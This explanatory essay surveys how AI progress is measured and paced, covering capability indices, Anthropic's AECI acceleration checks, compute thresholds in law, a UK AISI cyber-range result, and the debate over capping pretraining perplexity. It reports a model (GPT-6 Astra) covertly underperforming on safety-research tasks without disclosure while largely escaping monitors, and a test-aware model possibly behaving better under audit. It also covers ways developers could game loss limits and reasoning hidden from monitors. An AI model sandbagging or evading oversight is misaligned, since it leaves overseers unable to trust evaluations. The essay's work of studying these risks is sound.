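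Reasoning models arrived in 2024, at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where these models are strongest. The new benchmarks could have weighted the scale towards those areas, making steady progress look like the acceleration seen that year. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

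METR's data also show an acceleration in 2024, which seems to be independent confirmation, but they may have a similar flaw. The easiest quarter or so of METR's tasks are very short, and most of the others are longer and come from a separate collection. Longer tasks require many correct steps in a row, which magnifies small improvements. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 54%. Progress in METR's data speeds up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

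WeirdML showed no acceleration, but that does not settle whether the acceleration was real. Epoch suggests the reason is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it would not have the supposed distortion. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. An acceleration in 2024 still seems more likely than not to be real, but "twice as fast" is too uncertain to write into a rule.

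The time horizon is also misleading if read as a direct measure of capability. Lewis gives figures of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which would mean that one version update added more capability than the entire previous history of AI.

Other questions, such as how many months one country is behind another, do not depend on equal steps. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the date on which American models first passed a given Chinese one. In Epoch AI's September data, the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 in July 2026. An American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had passed that level in March, a little over four months earlier. Using the ends of Kimi K3's interval instead of its score gives a lag of roughly three to seven months.

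The same calculation gives a lag of about one month for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and seven and a half months for DeepSeek-V3.2 that December. The lag was shortest in early 2025, then grew, and had partly shrunk again by the summer of 2026. The data omit Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the Chinese model that led on Arena, and don't cover what companies keep private. Even so, a lag in months is a much more useful answer to Dafoe's question about the leader's margin than a difference in Arena votes.

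### How Anthropic uses its own version

Anthropic calculates a version of the index for its own models, the AECI, using both public and internal benchmarks. The scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In December 2026, Anthropic compared them with pretraining loss. It also reports them in its system cards, which describe its tests of each new model, and uses them there to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling in the pace of progress counts as a dramatic acceleration.

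If AI were making research much faster, each new model should arrive further above the previous trend. Anthropic therefore fits one line to its best models up to a chosen release and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported two versions:

- With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86.
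- With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

One of these is just below a doubling, and the other is more than twice as large. The larger figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6. Because the answer changes with where the analyst puts the break, Anthropic cannot use this measure to determine whether the pace has doubled.

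The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, used a simpler comparison. It extended the trend in models up to Opus 4.6 and measured how far above that line each newer model was. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error. The slope of the earlier trend was now 13.6 points a year instead of 15.7, so even the baseline depends on how Anthropic fits it.

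The cause of a real jump would also be uncertain. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's jump to the work of its human researchers but gave no details. A larger model or more training compute could have the same effect. AI could also be doing more and more of the research while the line stays straight, if the remaining problems are getting harder. The AECI is therefore better suited to prompting an investigation than to ruling out an acceleration.

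Outsiders have trouble checking it because some of the benchmarks are private and Epoch's September data have no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has also used surveys of its own staff as evidence, which METR (2026) criticised in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It said that the survey had problems with its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR has since made its own assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

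## Training compute, cyberattack tests and pretraining loss as triggers for decisions

Lawmakers who wanted stricter rules for the most capable models chose training compute as the trigger because developers can calculate it in advance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach the European threshold in 29 days and the Californian one in 289.

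Both thresholds are based on the assumption that more capable models take more compute to train, which is becoming less true. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the statement the same day, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

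SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, so most of the year's Claude models would seem to fall outside that duty. The statute counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so this holds only if McCandlish's figures include them too. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now drive most of the gains. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for the American threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover more models now, but the same progress in algorithms would make the new threshold less effective over time too.

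### Testing for the dangerous ability itself

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, and its hardest test is a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both of these OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every run that finished. Both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

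OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework, and the institute says its result supports the rating. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model at this level needs safeguards during development, while a model one level down needs them only before release. A test like this can therefore affect what a company may do with a model it hasn't yet released.

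A setup error gave the models extra access at the start of the test. Nobody was defending the network either, and a real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure capability but does not show much about what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. Even so, a model that does this for $168 can clearly carry out serious attacks, and better prompts or tools could not make that conclusion less alarming.

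A failure would have been much weaker evidence, because the testers might not have elicited the model's full ability, or the model might have underperformed without disclosing it. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when OpenAI framed the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when it framed the work as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

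The finding comes from research tasks, so it does not show that any model has deliberately failed a cyberattack test. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap between the two framings, which gives no extra reason to doubt that its failures on the simulated network were genuine. But a threshold that exempts low-scoring models depends on those models trying their best, which a regulator can no longer assume.

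### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is a test result, but a developer can obtain it before reinforcement learning begins. The developer takes text that the model has not trained on and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up the probability that the model gave to that token after seeing the ones before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

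loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(loss)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model, given "I really like", assigns "chocolate" a probability of 50%, that token contributes a loss of 0.69 to the average. At 5%, it contributes 3.00. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is also called "log-perplexity".

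Prediction is also a form of compression. A program can use fewer bits to store a token to which the model assigned a higher probability, so a lower loss means a shorter file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly uses the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor.

### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published that essay on 22 November 2026 to propose perplexity as a measure that companies could share. They would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to go below a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Meanwhile, it could keep selling its existing models and improving them with further training.

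机器之心 summarises his reasons. Loss condenses a broad range of abilities into one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and a company can measure it before the potentially risky reinforcement learning stage. Loss is close to the kind of predictive measure that Dafoe wanted. It also avoids one problem with GPT-6 Astra's scores. OpenAI found that the model's underperformance grew during reinforcement learning, and developers measure loss before that stage.

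OpenAI published loss values for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using text from its own codebase. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. Perplexity fell from 2.47 for GPT-4o to 2.08 for the unreleased model.

Most of the fall was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits a line with one bend to these values. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

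That number may be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. It doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token even if the model predicts text equally well. For example, a passage of 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 has a total loss of 90. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 80 longer tokens and the total loss stays at 90, the average rises to 1.125. It is unclear whether OpenAI's figures correct for this.

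Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, suggest that the acceleration is real but that a sevenfold speedup is unusual. The loss of its models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, which is about 0.043 a year and a little more than twice as fast. OpenAI's ratio is larger partly because its loss had been falling so slowly before. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart.

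Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in his proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

- Loss is hard to compare across companies.
- It is detached from tests that would tell a company what to do. Nobody can read off the loss at which a model becomes able to break into a network, for example.
- It does not account for progress outside pretraining.
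- Nobody knows its floor. Some text is unpredictable for any model, so loss cannot fall to zero, and a small improvement near the floor might matter more than a large one far above it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own text and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Claude 1, which is more than three years old, has a loss of 0.313, and OpenAI's best unreleased model has 0.732, but Claude 1 is obviously not the better model. A common limit of 0.70 would rule out every Claude model on Anthropic's curve, even Claude 1, but would not yet have stopped any of the models on OpenAI's.

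### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he sees three drawbacks, the most important being that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. His best evidence is OpenAI's own models, which Anthropic scored on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch index. Suppose companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89:

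| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI | With a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scores higher. Outsiders can check this ranking because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* publishes scores of 137.2 for GPT-4.5 and 146.8 for o3, with intervals that do not overlap.

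The gain in capability that accompanies a given drop in loss also varies widely. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by about 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

The example is somewhat unfair to Pachocki, who wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". There is also a case for stopping GPT-4.5, because it might well have become the stronger model if OpenAI had given it as much reinforcement learning as o3, and a limit on loss is meant to restrict that potential. But the limit would still have allowed o3, which was the more capable of the two models people could use.

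Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue if a limit held perplexity fixed. It uses data from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued (95% interval 35% to 75%).

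Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if his result carries over to the leading closed models, though he calls that "far from given". Companies facing a real cap would also move money and researchers into reinforcement learning, so more than half of the progress might continue. But progress after pretraining might slow if it depends on steadily better pretrained models.

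### Gaming the number

A developer facing a limit on pretraining loss would want its model's loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable.

A developer could do the same thing more discreetly. Suppose one token makes up a thousandth of the test text, and the developer trains the model to give it a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. The loss on that token is then 100, which adds about 0.1 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.80 would then have a measured loss of about 0.90, above the limit of 0.89, with almost no effect on its usefulness.

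An auditor who read the training code would probably catch that. 机器之心 reports subtler methods from Kaplan's post, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or using a training objective other than predicting the next token. Some of these have legitimate uses, so an auditor could struggle to tell whether a developer had cheated. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also give the model some extra training to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

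Kaplan's strongest point here is that a company can make its pretraining loss worse at almost no cost, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. To get a lower ECI, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. That is a good reason to prefer the ECI for a limit, although a model that secretly underperforms, as GPT-6 Astra did, could also lower the score without its developer lying.

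### Would a limit make training riskier?

Kaplan also expects companies under a cap to take smaller pretrained models and train them much more heavily with reinforcement learning. He considers this dangerous because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue high scores. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and if one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training will amplify the mistake.

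Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models, in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. According to 机器之心, the scores improved with the size and strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test and could have behaved better for that reason.

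Another problem with this evidence is that the four models differ mainly in their pretraining, while Kaplan's worry is about more intensive reinforcement learning. To test the effect of reinforcement learning, Anthropic would need to give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of it and audit each copy.

Better pretraining carries its own risk, because it can make models harder to monitor. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any. This finding is a large part of the case for limiting pretraining. Kaplan accepts it but replies that the models doing the monitoring also improve, and he thinks capping pretraining alone is the greater danger. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, and the answer could easily differ between developers, depending on how carefully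 each designs its rewards.

### What Kaplan would add

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, using a measure such as the ECI; whether models can evade the systems that monitor them; and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work humans still do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related figures, including the share of research and development that AI performs and how the company divides its compute.

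This would have flagged o3, but it requires more judgement because a developer might pass one measure and fail another. Outsiders would also need access to unreleased models to check any of the measures. That access matters because Anthropic's best unreleased model in November had an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. He also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

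### The AI Futures Project's verdict

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and concluded that it would be good, "but less good than other pacing proposals".

They are less worried than Pachocki about some of the four weaknesses he identifies. They think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared dataset, which would solve the comparison problem. The lack of a link to practical tests and the unknown floor mainly make it hard to decide when to impose a limit, and they think there is already enough reason to slow down now. They take progress outside pretraining more seriously, because they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to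 produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the cap.

Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is an "overhang". Researchers would keep discovering better pretraining algorithms while the limit was in force, leaving companies with a stock of unused improvements. If somebody stole these, or if the companies lifted the limit, capabilities could jump. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some version of this problem, and that a later jump makes the limit a mistake only if its harm outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would favour the proposal much more if it also limited progress in pretraining algorithms.

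Their support depends on a reasonable third party deciding whether companies have kept to the limit, and Pachocki does not say who that would be. Until someone takes on this role, each company would measure its own models on its own private text and report whether it had complied.
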